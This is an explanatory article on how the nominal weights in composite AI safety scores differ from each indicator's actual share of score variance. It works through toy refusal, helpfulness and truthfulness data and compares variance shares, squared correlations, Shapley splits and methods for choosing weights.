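# Nominal weights and variance shares in composite AI safety scores

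## What the weights in a safety score are supposed to mean

A composite score is a single number that combines several measurements, usually by multiplying each one by a weight and adding up the products. International bodies have long used composites to rank countries on competitiveness or technology, and researchers now build them to compare AI systems and companies on safety. Each measurement is called an indicator, and it may be a benchmark result, an auditor's mark against one criterion, or a grade for a whole domain such as governance. An indicator's nominal weight is the number the published formula multiplies it by, which the publisher sets before seeing how the scores are distributed.

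Nonprofits publish such scores for AI companies. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), for example, averages grades from six domains, while Stelling, Murray and colleagues built the SaferAI ratings in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) from 65 weighted criteria. They expect regulators, investors, businesses that deploy AI and civil society groups to use the results. Journalists treat such scores as rankings. In *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), Axios reported which company came first, which had risen and which had fallen.

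Publishers mostly choose weights by judgement. Stelling and colleagues weight each criterion by how important they judge it to be for managing risk. The OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008) describes a more formal procedure, budget allocation, in which experts divide a set of points among the indicators, giving more to those they want to stress. Other publishers weight everything equally. Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026), in *EmbodiedGovBench*, a benchmark of whether robots stay controllable and accountable, combine four components at 0.25 each and defend equal weights as a neutral default. Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli (2011), in *Ratings and rankings*, observe that both developers and users treat weights as judgements of relative importance. A 25% weight therefore seems to mean that the indicator counts for a quarter, though it is less obvious what quantity is being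 divided.

### A score for three models

Suppose a publisher tests three AI models on how often they refuse harmful requests, how often they answer harmless ones, and how often their answers are truthful. Each indicator is a percentage, and higher is better. Refusal gets half the weight and the other two get a quarter each.

| | Refuses harmful requests | Answers harmless requests | Answers truthfully | Composite score |
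|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal weight | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | |
| Model A | 90 | 50 | 60 | 72.5 |
| Model B | 80 | 90 | 62 | 78.0 |
| Model C | 70 | 70 | 58 | 67.0 |

Model A's total is 0.50 × 90 + 0.25 × 50 + 0.25 × 60 = 45 + 12.5 + 15 = 72.5. The same formula gives B 78 and C 67, so B ranks first.

The numbers are invented, but the tension between the first two columns is real. A model that refuses more of everything looks better on harmful requests and worse on harmless ones. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, ran eight safety benchmarks on up to 192 language models. They found correlations between −0.67 and −0.77 when they set two tests of refusing harmful requests against a test of answering harmless ones. Truthfulness was nearly independent of how strictly a model refused. (The toy example is less tidy on that last point, as the correlations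 below show.)

### Spread and correlation

The three models form the cohort, the set of systems scored together. Every statistic that follows describes this cohort and would change with a different one.

Variance measures how widely an indicator spreads across the cohort. The average refusal rate is 80, so A is 10 points above average, B is at the average and C is 10 points below. The squares of those deviations are 100, 0 and 100. Dividing their sum by the number of models less one gives a variance of 200 / 2 = 100. Some authors divide by the number of models instead, which changes all the variances in the same proportion and none of the shares discussed here. The standard deviation is the square root of the variance and is in the indicator's own units, so for refusal it is 10 points. The harmless-request indicator has a variance of 400 and a standard deviation of 20. Truthfulness has a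 variance of only 4 and a standard deviation of 2, because the three models are almost equally truthful. The composite has a variance of 30.25 and a standard deviation of 5.5.

Covariance measures whether two indicators move together. It is calculated by multiplying each model's deviations on the two indicators, adding the products, and dividing as before. For refusal and harmless answering, the product is 10 × (−20) = −200 for model A and zero for the other two models, so the covariance is −200 / 2 = −100. The negative sign means that models above average on one indicator tend to be below average on the other.

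The size of a covariance depends on the units of the indicators. Dividing it by both standard deviations gives the correlation, which has no units and always lies between −1 and 1. Here the correlation is −100 / (10 × 20) = −0.5. Truthfulness has a correlation of 0.5 with each of the other two indicators.

An indicator on which every model gets the same result has zero variance, so it cannot separate one model from another, even if it adds many points to every total. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues dropped such test items before their analysis because these items contain no information about differences within the cohort.

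### Putting indicators on a common scale

The toy indicators are all percentages, so adding them makes some sense. Because many composites mix units, their builders rescale the indicators before adding them. Paruolo and colleagues describe the two usual rescaling methods.

Min-max scaling subtracts the lowest value from each score and divides by the range, so that the worst system gets 0 and the best gets 1. The models' truthfulness scores of 60, 62 and 58 become 0.5, 1 and 0. A gap of four percentage points now fills the entire scale, as does the gap of forty points on harmless requests. The OECD handbook warns that an indicator whose values lie within a small interval can gain influence on the composite from min-max scaling. An outlier has the opposite effect. If a fourth model joined with a truthfulness of 20, the first three would score about 0.95, 1 and 0.90, and so would differ only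 slightly.

Indicators with the same range can have different variances. In the toy data, each scaled indicator has a variance of 0.25 only because the three models are evenly spaced on every column. In a cohort of ten, the variance is 0.10 if nine models score 0 and one scores 1, but 0.28 if five score 0 and five score 1.

Standardisation sets the variance directly by subtracting each indicator's average and dividing by its standard deviation, which gives every indicator an average of 0 and a variance of 1. For models A, B and C, refusal becomes 1, 0 and −1; harmless answering becomes −1, 1 and 0; and truthfulness becomes 0, 1 and −1. The correlations stay at −0.5, 0.5 and 0.5, since neither method changes them.

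Both methods have drawbacks. Paruolo and colleagues note that standardisation can work badly when a distribution is very skewed, and that it spoils comparison between editions of an index if the averages and variances shift from year to year. Min-max scaling keeps the scale fixed between editions, provided the publisher keeps the same endpoints. Company scorecards often avoid the choice because reviewers mark every item on one scale, such as 0 to 100% or a school grade. Each item's marks then keep whatever spread the reviewers gave them.

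### Three readings of a 25% weight

Truthfulness has a nominal weight of 25%. A reader could interpret this weight as an exchange rate, the amount of one indicator that makes up for a loss on another. Munda and Nardo (2005), in *Constructing Consistent Composite Indicators*, define this rate by comparing two countries with the same composite score. If one country is a unit worse on some variable, the rate is how much better it must be on a second variable to keep the tie. For a weighted sum, the rate is the ratio of the two weights and is the same at every level of performance. In the toy score, a model that loses one point on truthfulness can make up for it by gaining one point on harmless requests, while a model that loses ten points on refusing harmful requests must gain twenty on harmless ones.

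This reading needs only the formula, not data about the cohort, but it depends on the units. Munda and Nardo imagine a sustainability index on which a loss of one percentage point of protected species is worth 100 million euros of national income. If income is measured per head instead, the same trade-off might be 100 euros, so the ratio of the weights has to fall from 100 million to 100. Rescaling also changes the trade-off that a given set of weights implies. After min-max scaling of the toy data, one percentage point of truthfulness is a quarter of the scale and one point of answering harmless requests is a fortieth. If the printed weights stay the same, a model now needs ten more points on harmless requests to offset one point lost on truthfulness.

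A reader might instead take the weight to be the indicator's share of the points available, as in an exam where a 25% section carries 25 of the 100 marks. This reading holds for truthfulness in the toy score, both before and after scaling, and is probably what most people have in mind when they see percentages that add up to 100. However, an indicator's share of the available points doesn't determine how much it separates the models. Truthfulness gives the three models 15, 15.5 and 14.5 of its 25 points, which is about a fifth of each model's total but separates them by at most one point.

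Examiners are familiar with this problem. *The achieved weightings of assessment objectives as a source of validity evidence* (2014) describes official criteria that limit the proportion of marks for each kind of knowledge or skill, and notes that the weightings an examination achieves may still differ from the intended ones. According to *The achieved weights of examination components*, the components of an examination rarely all contribute equally to the final results.

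A ranking is based on the differences between the systems' scores. Model B beats model C by 11 points, with 5 from refusal, 5 from harmless answering and 1 from truthfulness. B's 5.5-point lead over model A breaks down quite differently, since B loses 5 points on refusal but gains 10 on harmless answering and 0.5 on truthfulness. Describing the whole cohort requires a figure that combines all the pairs.

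The variance share measures how much an indicator contributes to differences in the composite score. It is the covariance of the weighted indicator with the composite, divided by the variance of the composite, and psychometricians call it the effective weight. For truthfulness it is 2.75 / 30.25, or 9%. For refusal and harmless answering it is 13.75 / 30.25, or 45% each. So two indicators with the same printed weight of 25% have variance shares that differ by a factor of five, and the larger share equals that of the indicator with double the weight. Paruolo and colleagues describe how one of four equally weighted pillars in an index might likewise contribute little or nothing because it varies little or does not correlate with the rest.

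Scaling changes the picture again:

| What 25% on truthfulness amounts to | Percentages as measured | After min-max scaling |
|---|---|---|
| Points on harmless requests that offset one point of truthfulness | 1 | 10 |
| Share of the points available | 25% | 25% |
| Share of the variance of the composite | 9% | 36% |

In the scaled version, refusal accounts for 57% of the variance and harmless answering for only 7%. The indicators now have equal variances, so the correlations between them must account for the remaining gap between shares and weights. Harmless answering is negatively correlated with refusal, the most heavily weighted indicator, so the two partly cancel. Truthfulness is positively correlated with both.

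Standardising the indicators and weighting them equally does not guarantee that they count equally. Beauducel and Kock (2026) make this point in *Purely analytic composites* and credit it to earlier work by Frederick Oswald and colleagues. In the toy data, when each standardised indicator has a weight of one third, truthfulness accounts for half the variance of the total and the other two indicators account for a quarter each.

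### What is in question

Variance shares are easy to calculate, but they may not be shares in the ordinary sense. If we remove model C from the cohort and return to the original percentages, only the gap between B and A is left, and refusal's share of it is −91%, harmless answering's 182% and truthfulness's 9%. These add up to 100%, but an ordinary share can't be negative or exceed 100%. *What Differential Weighting of Subsets of Items Does and Does Not Accomplish* (Carlson, 2014) shows that a component's unique contribution to the variance of a composite has an unambiguous definition only when the components are uncorrelated, and safety indicators usually are correlated. Whether the third reading of a weight can be computed therefore depends on which definition one accepts and what one gives up by accepting it.

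In the same example, dropping one model moved refusal's share from 45% to −91%. Becker, Saisana and colleagues make the general point in *Optimising Composite Indicators with Sensitivity Analysis* that an indicator's influence on a composite depends on the sample. Samples in AI safety are small. The Future of Life Institute grades nine companies, and Stelling and colleagues score twelve. A share calculated from so few cases might reflect a lasting feature of the industry, or just one unusual company or a generous reviewer.

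Even a reliable variance share might be the wrong figure to care about. *A more generally useful measure of the weight of examination components* questions whether measures based on variance or rank order suit examinations that do not grade candidates against one another. The Future of Life Institute tells its reviewers to grade against absolute standards, although the press reports the ranks. If all nine companies did equally well on a vital safeguard, its variance share would be zero, but that may not be a reason for the publisher to change anything.

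## How the variance of a weighted score is divided among its indicators

Variance shares come from an identity that holds for every weighted sum. Call the indicators x₁, x₂ and so on, their nominal weights w₁, w₂ and so on, and the composite y, so that y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …. A model's distance from the average composite is the sum of its weighted distances from the average of each indicator. Squaring that sum gives the square of every weighted distance, plus twice the product of every pair. Averaging over the cohort turns the squares into variances and the products into covariances:

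Var(y) = Σ wᵢ² Var(xᵢ) + 2 Σ wᵢwⱼ Cov(xᵢ, xⱼ)

The formula for the variance of a weighted score has one squared term for each indicator and one cross term for each pair of indicators. Beauducel and Kock take it from Frederic Lord and Melvin Novick's 1968 textbook on test scores.

For the toy score of three models, the terms fit into a grid:

| | Refusal | Harmless answering | Truthfulness | Row total | Variance share |
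|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 25 | −12.5 | 1.25 | 13.75 | 45% |
| Harmless answering | −12.5 | 25 | 1.25 | 13.75 | 45% |
| Truthfulness | 1.25 | 1.25 | 0.25 | 2.75 | 9% |

The diagonal cells hold the squared terms. Refusal has a weight of 0.5 and a variance of 100, so its diagonal cell is 0.5² × 100 = 25. The other cells hold the cross terms, and each pair appears twice, once in each indicator's row. For refusal and harmless answering, each of the two cells is 0.5 × 0.25 × (−100) = −12.5. The nine cells add up to 30.25, the variance of the composite.

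Each row total is the covariance of one weighted indicator with the composite, because the covariance with a sum is the sum of the covariances. Dividing it by the composite's variance gives the indicator's variance share, wᵢ Cov(xᵢ, y) / Var(y). Paruolo and colleagues credit this measure, also called the effective weight, to Stanley and Wang (1968) and Wang and Stanley (1970).

The shares add up to 100% because the rows make up the whole grid, and the row totals therefore sum to Cov(y, y), which is Var(y). This is true for any distribution of scores, whether or not the indicators are linearly related. But if all three models had the same composite score, every row total would be zero, no matter how widely the indicators varied, and the shares would be undefined.

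Comparing the models two at a time gives the same figures. Refusal accounts for 45% of the gap between B and C and −91% of the gap between B and A. It contributes 10 points to the 5.5-point gap between A and C, or 182%. Averaging these percentages, with each pair weighted by the square of its gap, gives 45%, which is refusal's variance share. The gap between B and C is twice as wide as either of the others, so it counts four times as much. For any weighted sum and any cohort, an indicator's variance share is an average of its shares of all the gaps in the ranking, in which the widest gaps count most.

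A share is negative when the negative cross terms in a row outweigh the squared term. *Variance Allocation and Shapley Value* (Colini-Baldeschi, Scarsini and Vaccari, 2016) gives a minimal example with two investments, where the second always moves twice as far as the first and in the opposite direction. The variances are 1 and 4 and the covariance is −2, so the sum has a variance of 1 + 4 − 4 = 1. The row totals are 1 − 2 = −1 and 4 − 2 = 2, and the shares are −100% and 200%. An investor would call the first investment a hedge because holding it makes the total less variable.

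In a safety score with positive weights, an indicator has a negative share exactly when it correlates negatively with the composite. Models with high totals then tend to do worse than average on that indicator, and it narrows the gaps between models that the other indicators create. This could happen in benchmark data, since Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found strong negative correlations between tests of refusal and tests of answering harmless requests.

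### Weight, spread and correlation

Since a covariance is a correlation multiplied by two standard deviations, the share can also be written as a product:

variance share = wᵢ × SD(xᵢ) / SD(y) × corr(xᵢ, y)

Truthfulness accounts for 0.25 × 2 / 5.5 × 1 = 9% of the composite's variance. It correlates perfectly with the composite, but its tiny spread keeps its share small. Harmless answering accounts for 0.25 × 20 / 5.5 × 0.5 = 45%, because its wide spread more than offsets its modest correlation.

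The nominal weight is only one of the three factors, but changing it also affects the other two because it changes the composite. When the indicators are uncorrelated, the cross terms are zero and each indicator's share is proportional to its squared weight times its variance. Three uncorrelated, standardised indicators with weights of 50%, 25% and 25% therefore have shares of 67%, 17% and 17%. Paruolo and colleagues point out that even in this simple case, the relative importance of two indicators is the square of the ratio of their weights, so it matches the ratio of the nominal weights only if the weights are equal.

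Even when standardised indicators have equal weights, their shares of the variance depend on their correlations. If there are p such indicators and each has a weight of 1, every squared term is 1, so the variance of the total score is p plus twice the sum of the pairwise correlations, a formula Beauducel and Kock credit to Oswald, Putka and Ock (2015). An indicator's share is 1 plus the sum of its correlations with the others, divided by that variance. In the toy data, the numerators are 1 − 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 for refusal, 1 for harmless answering and 1 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 2 for truthfulness, which gives the shares of a quarter, a quarter and a half reported earlier.

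The shares are equal only if each indicator's correlations add up to the same amount. This is always true with two indicators, and it is true with three or more if every pair is equally correlated. Brown, an education researcher, cites Wang and Stanley for the finding that standardising comes closest to giving test items equal effective weights. That finding is consistent with unequal shares, because standardising removes differences in spread, which can be very large, but not differences in correlation.

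### The dean's three indicators

Paruolo and colleagues illustrate the problem with the example of a university dean who evaluates her faculty on publications, on teaching, and on office hours and administration. She considers the three equally important and averages them, so each has a weight of one third.

Suppose first that the indicators are uncorrelated, but that publications have a variance of 7 while teaching and administration have variances of 1. The variance of the average is (7 + 1 + 1) / 9 = 1. Publications account for 7/9 of it, or 78%, even if a dean wanted to give research only a third of the influence. Teaching and administration account for 1/9 each, or 11%.

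Paruolo and colleagues measure an indicator's importance by its squared correlation with the composite, which equals its share of the variance when indicators are uncorrelated. In their example, both the preprint and the journal version give teaching and administration a share of 1/63 (1.6%) each, which makes each 1/49 as important as publications. The general formula later in the paper gives each a share of 1/9, which makes it 1/7 as important. The covariance of teaching with the average is 1/3, and the formula divides its square, 1/9, by the variance of teaching, which is 1. Dividing by the variance of publications, which is 7, produces the printed 1/63. The squared correlations of uncorrelated indicators must also add up to 1, but the printed values add up to 0.81. The error overstates the imbalance by a factor of seven, but the dean's problem remains, because publications are still seven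 times as important as teaching or administration.

Now suppose the dean standardises her indicators, so that all three variances are 1, and that teaching and administration have a correlation of 0.7 while publications remain uncorrelated with both. Without the common factor of 1/9, the grid adds up to 1 + 1 + 1 + 0.7 + 0.7 = 4.4. The row total for publications is 1, and those for teaching and administration are 1.7 each.

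| | Publications | Teaching | Administration | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal weight | 33% | 33% | 33% | 100% |
| Variance share | 23% | 39% | 39% | 100% |
| Squared correlation with the composite | 0.23 | 0.66 | 0.66 | 1.54 |

Paruolo and colleagues imagine a faculty member complaining that research has become dispensable because teaching counts about three times as much. That figure is the ratio of the squared correlations, 2.9 to 1, whereas the ratio of the variance shares is only 1.7 to 1. Both ratios are correct. Because the three indicators here are standardised and equally weighted, each one's variance share is proportional to its row total and its squared correlation is proportional to the square of that total, so 1.7 becomes 1.7² = 2.9. An auditor who reports squared correlations will therefore find such an index more lopsided than an auditor who reports variance shares would,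 using the same data and weights.

Beauducel and Kock use "variance contribution" to mean the squared correlation, so in their scheme an indicator with twice the weight of another ought to contribute four times as much. Their method for achieving this is one of several formulas that calculate weights from target shares.

### Contributing to a score and predicting it

The squared correlation is the fraction of the composite's variance that a straight-line prediction from one indicator accounts for. In the toy data it is 25% for refusal, 25% for harmless answering and 100% for truthfulness. The truthfulness results alone are enough to predict all three composites exactly, because the composite rises by 2.75 points for every point of truthfulness. Only 0.25 of those 2.75 points come from truthfulness itself, which is why its variance share is 9%. The other 2.5 points come from refusal and harmless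 answering, whose combined contribution happens to rise in step with truthfulness in this cohort.

An indicator can predict a score that doesn't include it. Suppose a publisher drops an indicator from the formula, and the indicator's correlation with the remaining score is 0.7. Its variance share is zero because its weight is zero, but its squared correlation with the score is 49%.

The correlation ratio does not assume a straight-line relationship between the indicator and the composite. Paruolo and colleagues take it from Karl Pearson, who asked in 1905 what the average variance of one quantity would be if another were held fixed. To calculate it, we group the systems by their result on the indicator, take the variance of the composite within each group, and average over the groups. The correlation ratio is the proportion by which this average is smaller than the composite's total variance.

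The correlation ratio matters most when an indicator's relationship with the composite is curved. In a hypothetical set of six models, two refuse little, two refuse moderately and two refuse a great deal, at evenly spaced levels. The moderate pair have composites of 75 and 85, while each of the other pairs has 55 and 65, perhaps because the strictest models lose more points by refusing harmless requests than they gain by refusing harmful ones. Refusal then has zero correlation with the composite and a variance share of zero. But the composite's variance is 114 across all six models and only 25 among models with the same level of refusal, so the correlation ratio is 78%.

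Paruolo and colleagues object that effective weights assume covariances capture all the dependence between the indicators. The arithmetic does not need this assumption, because the grid adds up to the variance of the composite whatever shape the relationships take. Colini-Baldeschi and colleagues stress that their version of the result assumes no particular distribution. The objection does apply to a reader who takes a share of zero to mean that refusal is irrelevant to the ranking.

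The correlation ratio is also harder to estimate. If nine companies have nine different marks on an indicator, each group contains one company, so there is no variance within groups and the ratio is 1 for any indicator. Analysts avoid this by fitting a smooth curve, but the estimate then depends on how smooth the curve is. For one indicator in a ranking of 503 universities, Paruolo and colleagues obtained values from 0.64 to 0.90 as they varied the smoothing, while a straight line gave 0.63. With a straight line, the correlation ratio reduces to the squared correlation, and nine or twelve companies are probably too few to support a more complex fit.

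Another approach counts only what an indicator adds beyond the others. Nguyen (2022), in *Variance-Based Sensitivity Analysis*, defines an indicator's independent contribution as the proportion of the composite's variance that would remain, on average, if all the other indicators were fixed. In the dean's second case, fixing the others does not change the variance of publications, so their contribution is still 1 / 4.4 = 23%. A lecturer's administrative record accounts for 49% of the variance in teaching, so teaching contributes only 0.51 / 4.4 = 12%, as does administration. Publications are therefore about twice as important as each of the others by this measure, although they were the least important by both earlier measures.

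Nguyen found a similar divergence in the 2018 Human Development Index, which gives equal weight to life expectancy, education and income and combines them with a geometric mean. The correlations between the three are 0.82 or higher. He rescaled each set of measures to total 100%. On the measure that includes what an indicator has in common with the others, the three shares were almost equal, at 31%, 34% and 34%. On the independent measure, life expectancy's share was only 15% and education's was 49%.

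Unique contributions leave part of the variance unassigned. In the dean's case they add up to only 46%, and the remaining 54% belongs to teaching and administration jointly. In a small cohort they can all be zero, as they are for the three models in the toy example, where any two indicators determine the third exactly. Stelling and colleagues score twelve companies on 65 criteria. With so few companies, a linear formula could almost certainly reproduce any one criterion from the other 64. Every unique contribution would then be zero, mainly because the cohort is small.

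All these measures agree when the indicators are uncorrelated and the relationships are linear. Carlson found that a component's contribution to the variance has an unambiguous definition in this same case.

### Can a share be negative?

Paruolo and colleagues have a more basic objection to effective weights, which is that they can be negative. They therefore call such a weight an improper apportioning of the variance and say that it "cannot be interpreted as a 'bit' of variance". The correlation ratio is never negative, and for each indicator it gives the expected fall in the score's variance if that indicator could be fixed.

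The objection is correct about the word "share", which suggests parts of a whole. Correlation ratios aren't parts of a whole either, because they don't add up to 1. In the dean's second case they total 1.54. Saltelli, Saisana and Paruolo acknowledge this shortcoming in *Weights and importance in linear aggregation*. Their ratios for the indicators of two university rankings add up to 4.61 and 2.22, and they rescale each set to total 100% before comparing it with the nominal weights. One indicator, the number of alumni who have won Nobel Prizes or Fields Medals, has a ratio of 0.70, which means that fixing the indicator would remove 70% of the variance. Its rescaled importance of 15% can't be interpreted this way, because it depends on how many other indicators the ranking contains and how strongly they correlate with the total.

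The squared correlation used by Paruolo and colleagues is never negative, but its values need not add up to 100%, which is a serious drawback when comparing them with weights that do. It also discards information that a negative share carries. In the example of the two investments, both assets have a squared correlation of 1 with the total, although one makes the total more variable and the other makes it less variable.

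### Averaging over every order

Game theory provides a measure that adds up to 100% and is never negative, as well as a new argument for the variance share. The Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953, divides the proceeds of a joint project among its participants. The participants join one at a time, and each is credited with the resulting change in the project's worth. That change depends on who has already joined, so the Shapley value averages it over all possible orders.

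To apply this to a composite, Colini-Baldeschi and colleagues define the worth of a set of components as the variance of their sum. The three indicators in the toy score can be added in six orders. Harmless answering comes first in two of them and adds its own variance of 25. In one order it joins after refusal alone and adds 25 − 2 × 12.5 = 0. In another it joins after truthfulness alone and adds 25 + 2 × 1.25 = 27.5. In the last two it comes after both and adds 25 − 25 + 2.5 = 2.5. The average is (25 + 25 + 0 + 27.5 + 2.5 + 2.5) / 6 = 13.75, which equals the row total for harmless answering in the grid.

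Colini-Baldeschi and colleagues prove that averaging a component's contribution to the variance over every order in which the components can be added always gives the sum of its row in the covariance matrix. For any two components, the one added later contributes their whole cross term, which is twice their covariance. Each is added later in half of the orders, so on average each gets half the cross term, which is the covariance in its row. *Portfolio risk allocation through Shapley value* (2021) derives the same rule for investment portfolios, and *Geometrical representation and dependence structure of three-dimensional Bernoulli distributions* (2025) applies it to three yes-or-no variables, the form that pass-or-fail audit criteria take.

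An indicator's row total is also the average of what it adds to the variance when it comes first and what it adds when it comes last, so there is no need to compute the intermediate orders. Harmless answering alone would produce a variance of 25, and removing it from the composite would reduce the variance by 2.5. Both figures are reasonable measures of its contribution, and the row total of 13.75 is halfway between them.

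Shapley showed that his rule is the only one with all four of these properties. The parts add up to the total. Two participants who would add the same amount to every group get the same part. A participant who never adds anything gets nothing. If a project's worth is the sum of two other worths, each participant's part is the sum of its parts in those two. These properties don't necessarily make the variance share the only fair measure, even though they sound like requirements for any fair division.

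However, the four properties don't determine what the project is. Colini-Baldeschi and colleagues relate their work to a separate literature that uses Shapley values to rank the predictors in a regression. In that literature, the worth of a set of indicators is the proportion of the full composite's variance that those indicators together predict. An indicator outside the set remains part of the composite, but the analyst doesn't know its value. The resulting parts add up to 100% and are never negative, because an extra indicator never makes the best-fitting prediction worse. They generally differ from the variance shares.

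Two standardised indicators with weights in the ratio 3 to 1 and a correlation of 0.7 have variance shares of 78% and 22%. The more heavily weighted indicator explains 96% of the score's variance by itself, and the other explains 68%. If the indicators are added one at a time and each is credited with the additional variance it explains, the heavier one gets 96% when added first and 32% when added second. Averaging over the two orders gives it 64% and the lighter one 36%.

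This table gives all the measures for the two worked examples, as percentages of the composite's variance:

| | Publications, teaching, administration | Refusal, harmless answering, truthfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Nominal weight | 33, 33, 33 | 50, 25, 25 |
| Variance share (also the Shapley split of the variance of partial sums) | 23, 39, 39 | 45, 45, 9 |
| Squared correlation | 23, 66, 66 | 25, 25, 100 |
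| Unique contribution | 23, 12, 12 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Shapley split of explained variance | 23, 39, 39 | 21, 21, 58 |

The two Shapley splits coincide in the dean's case because publications are uncorrelated with everything else, and teaching and administration are interchangeable. Any rule of this kind must therefore divide the remaining variance equally between teaching and administration. The two splits differ widely in the toy score, where truthfulness gets 58% of the explained variance because it predicts the total so well.

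The difference is clearest for an indicator that has been dropped from the score. If a score consists of a single indicator, and an unused measurement has a correlation of 0.7 with it, that measurement explains 49% of the score's variance when it is entered first and adds nothing when it is entered second. The split of explained variance averages the two orders, so it gives the measurement 24.5% of a score that does not include it. This may be sensible in a regression, where the analyst wants to find out which variables matter. But the formula of a safety score is public, so we already know which indicators it uses, and it would be strange to give a share to a measurement outside the formula.

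### Axioms for the covariance rule

Economists reached the covariance rule independently. In *Inequality Decomposition by Factor Components*, Shorrocks (1982) considered how much each source of income, such as earnings, investments or government transfers, contributes to inequality in total income. This is the same problem as dividing the variance of a composite score, with people in place of models and income sources in place of weighted indicators. He proposed principles for such a decomposition and worked out what they imply.

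He sets four main requirements. The contributions must add up to total inequality. A component that is the same for everyone must contribute nothing. One component's contribution must not depend on how finely the analyst subdivides the others. And if the total has just two components, with the same set of values distributed differently among the people, the two must contribute equally. Together with conditions of continuity and symmetry, these requirements leave only one rule, under which each component's share of total inequality is its covariance with the total divided by the variance of the total. The rule is the same for every standard measure of inequality, not just the variance.

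The requirement about subdivision rules out alternatives to the covariance rule, and it matters for scorecards. One alternative is to split each cross term in proportion to the two squared terms, on the grounds that the larger indicator should get more of what the two have in common. For the pair with weights of 3 to 1 and a correlation of 0.7, this gives shares of 90% and 10%. If the publisher then lists the heavier indicator as two identical items with half the weight each, no company's score changes, but the combined share of the two items is 84%. Under the covariance rule, it is 78% before and after. Colini-Baldeschi and colleagues note that their Shapley value has the corresponding property that merging several components gives the merged component the sum of their shares. The variance share of a domain is therefore the sum of the shares of its criteria, so an auditor can work at either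 level without getting conflicting results. Squared correlations lack this property. In the dean's second case, teaching and administration each have a squared correlation of 0.66, but the sum of the two indicators has one of 0.77.

Variance is in squared points, but the gaps that readers see are in points, so one could argue for dividing the standard deviation, which is also in points. Colini-Baldeschi and colleagues calculate Shapley values for both. Their example has three uncorrelated components with standard deviations of 1, 2 and 3. The components' shares of the variance are 1/14, 4/14 and 9/14, or 7%, 29% and 64%, while their Shapley shares of the standard deviation are 12%, 31% and 57%. The Shapley shares of the standard deviation also depend on how the components are grouped, since merging the two larger ones raises the smallest one's share from 12% to 15%. Shorrocks's principles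 rule out this dependence and give 7%, 29% and 64% for the standard deviation as well. Shapley's axioms and Shorrocks's principles therefore give the same division of the variance but different divisions of the standard deviation.

The grid and its row totals are exact algebra, so everyone who starts from the same scores and weights will get the same numbers. Calling a row total an indicator's contribution is a convention, because it assigns half of each cross term to each indicator in the pair. This convention is well supported for anyone who wants contributions that add up and don't depend on how the publisher groups the criteria, though some contributions may be negative.

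It is reasonable to use different measures for different questions. A journalist who wants to know where the gaps between companies came from should use variance shares. A regulator who can verify only one indicator, and wants to estimate the total from it, should choose the one with the highest squared correlation with the total. In the toy score, that indicator is truthfulness, which has the smallest variance share.

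## Calculating weights that produce the intended shares

Giving an indicator a weight of 25% usually doesn't make it account for a quarter of the variance. A publisher who wants that share has to calculate the weights from the intended contributions, which Paruolo and colleagues call the inverse problem. This is harder than calculating contributions from weights, because changing one weight changes every indicator's contribution. The answer also depends on how the publisher measures contributions. Positive weights can produce almost any set of variance shares, but they often can't produce the intended squared correlations.

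### Correcting the weights step by step

The earliest solutions are iterative. Beauducel and Kock credit Wilks (1938), in *Weighting systems for linear functions of correlated variables*, and Dunnette and Hoggatt (1957) with iterative procedures for equalising the contributions of standardised indicators. Such a procedure starts from equal weights and calculates each indicator's contribution. It then raises the weights of indicators that contribute too little, lowers the others, and repeats until the contributions are close enough to equal.

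The dean's second case, in which the only correlation is 0.7, between teaching and administration, shows one such step. Equal weights give publications 23% of the variance and the other two 39% each. To equalize the shares, the dean could multiply each weight by the square root of the ratio of its intended share to its actual share, which is 1.21 for publications and 0.93 for the other two. Rescaled to add up to 100%, the weights are 39%, 30% and 30%, and each indicator accounts for exactly a third of the variance. One step is enough only because publications are uncorrelated with the other two indicators. Normally, correcting one indicator's share changes the others, and the dean would have to repeat the step several times.

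### A formula for squared correlations

Paruolo and colleagues found a solution that needs no iteration, for a publisher who measures contributions by squared correlations. It is easiest to follow for standardised indicators. Let R be the table of correlations between the indicators, w the column of weights and t the column of targets. The covariance of each indicator with the composite is the sum of its correlations with all the indicators, each multiplied by that indicator's weight, and in matrix notation these covariances form the column Rw. Dividing them all by the composite's standard deviation turns them into correlations without changing their proportions. The correlations are therefore in the intended proportions when Rw is proportional to t, which means that

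w is proportional to R⁻¹t

where R⁻¹ is the inverse of R, the matrix that undoes multiplication by R. If the indicators are not standardised, the covariance matrix replaces R, and each target must first be multiplied by the indicator's standard deviation.

Beauducel and Kock derive the same formula for standardised indicators, without citing the earlier paper, and call the result a purely analytic composite. They mean that the proportions in which the indicators relate to the total depend only on the targets. The weights still depend on the data, because R does.

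The targets in t are ratios of correlations, so they must be the square roots of the intended ratios of squared correlations. This is easy to get wrong, and the paper uses the pattern 1, 1, 1, 2, 2 in two ways. In the simulation, the numbers are targets for the correlations, so the last two indicators are meant to have four times the squared correlation of the others. In the accompanying script, they are the intended squared correlations, and the script takes their square roots first, so the last two indicators have only twice the squared correlation of the others.

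For the dean's second case, the two definitions of an equal contribution lead to different weights. All figures are percentages for publications, teaching and administration, in that order:

| What the dean makes equal | Weights | Variance shares | Squared correlations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | 33, 33, 33 | 23, 39, 39 | 23, 66, 66 |
| Variance shares | 39, 30, 30 | 33, 33, 33 | 33, 57, 57 |
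| Squared correlations | 46, 27, 27 | 46, 27, 27 | 46, 46, 46 |

In the last row, the variance shares equal the weights. This always happens when the indicators' correlations with the composite are equal, because a standardised indicator's variance share is proportional to its weight times its correlation with the composite. A dean who equalises the squared correlations therefore raises publications' share of the variance from too little to nearly half, which is too much.

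### The 2026 simulation

Beauducel and Kock illustrate their formula with five indicators in six simulated populations. The standard deviation of the correlations between indicators rises from 0.01 in the first population to 0.23 in the sixth. As this spread increases, the indicators of an ordinary composite with equal weights differ more in their correlations with the total. In the purely analytic composite, all five indicators correlate equally with the total within each population.

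With the weights 1, 1, 1, 2, 2, the ordinary composite produces the intended ratio of four to one between the squared correlations when the spread is 0.01, but not when it is 0.23. The purely analytic composite produces it in all six populations, because the formula guarantees the ratio when the correlations are known exactly, as they are in a simulated population. The simulation therefore illustrates the algebra but doesn't test how the method performs on a small sample.

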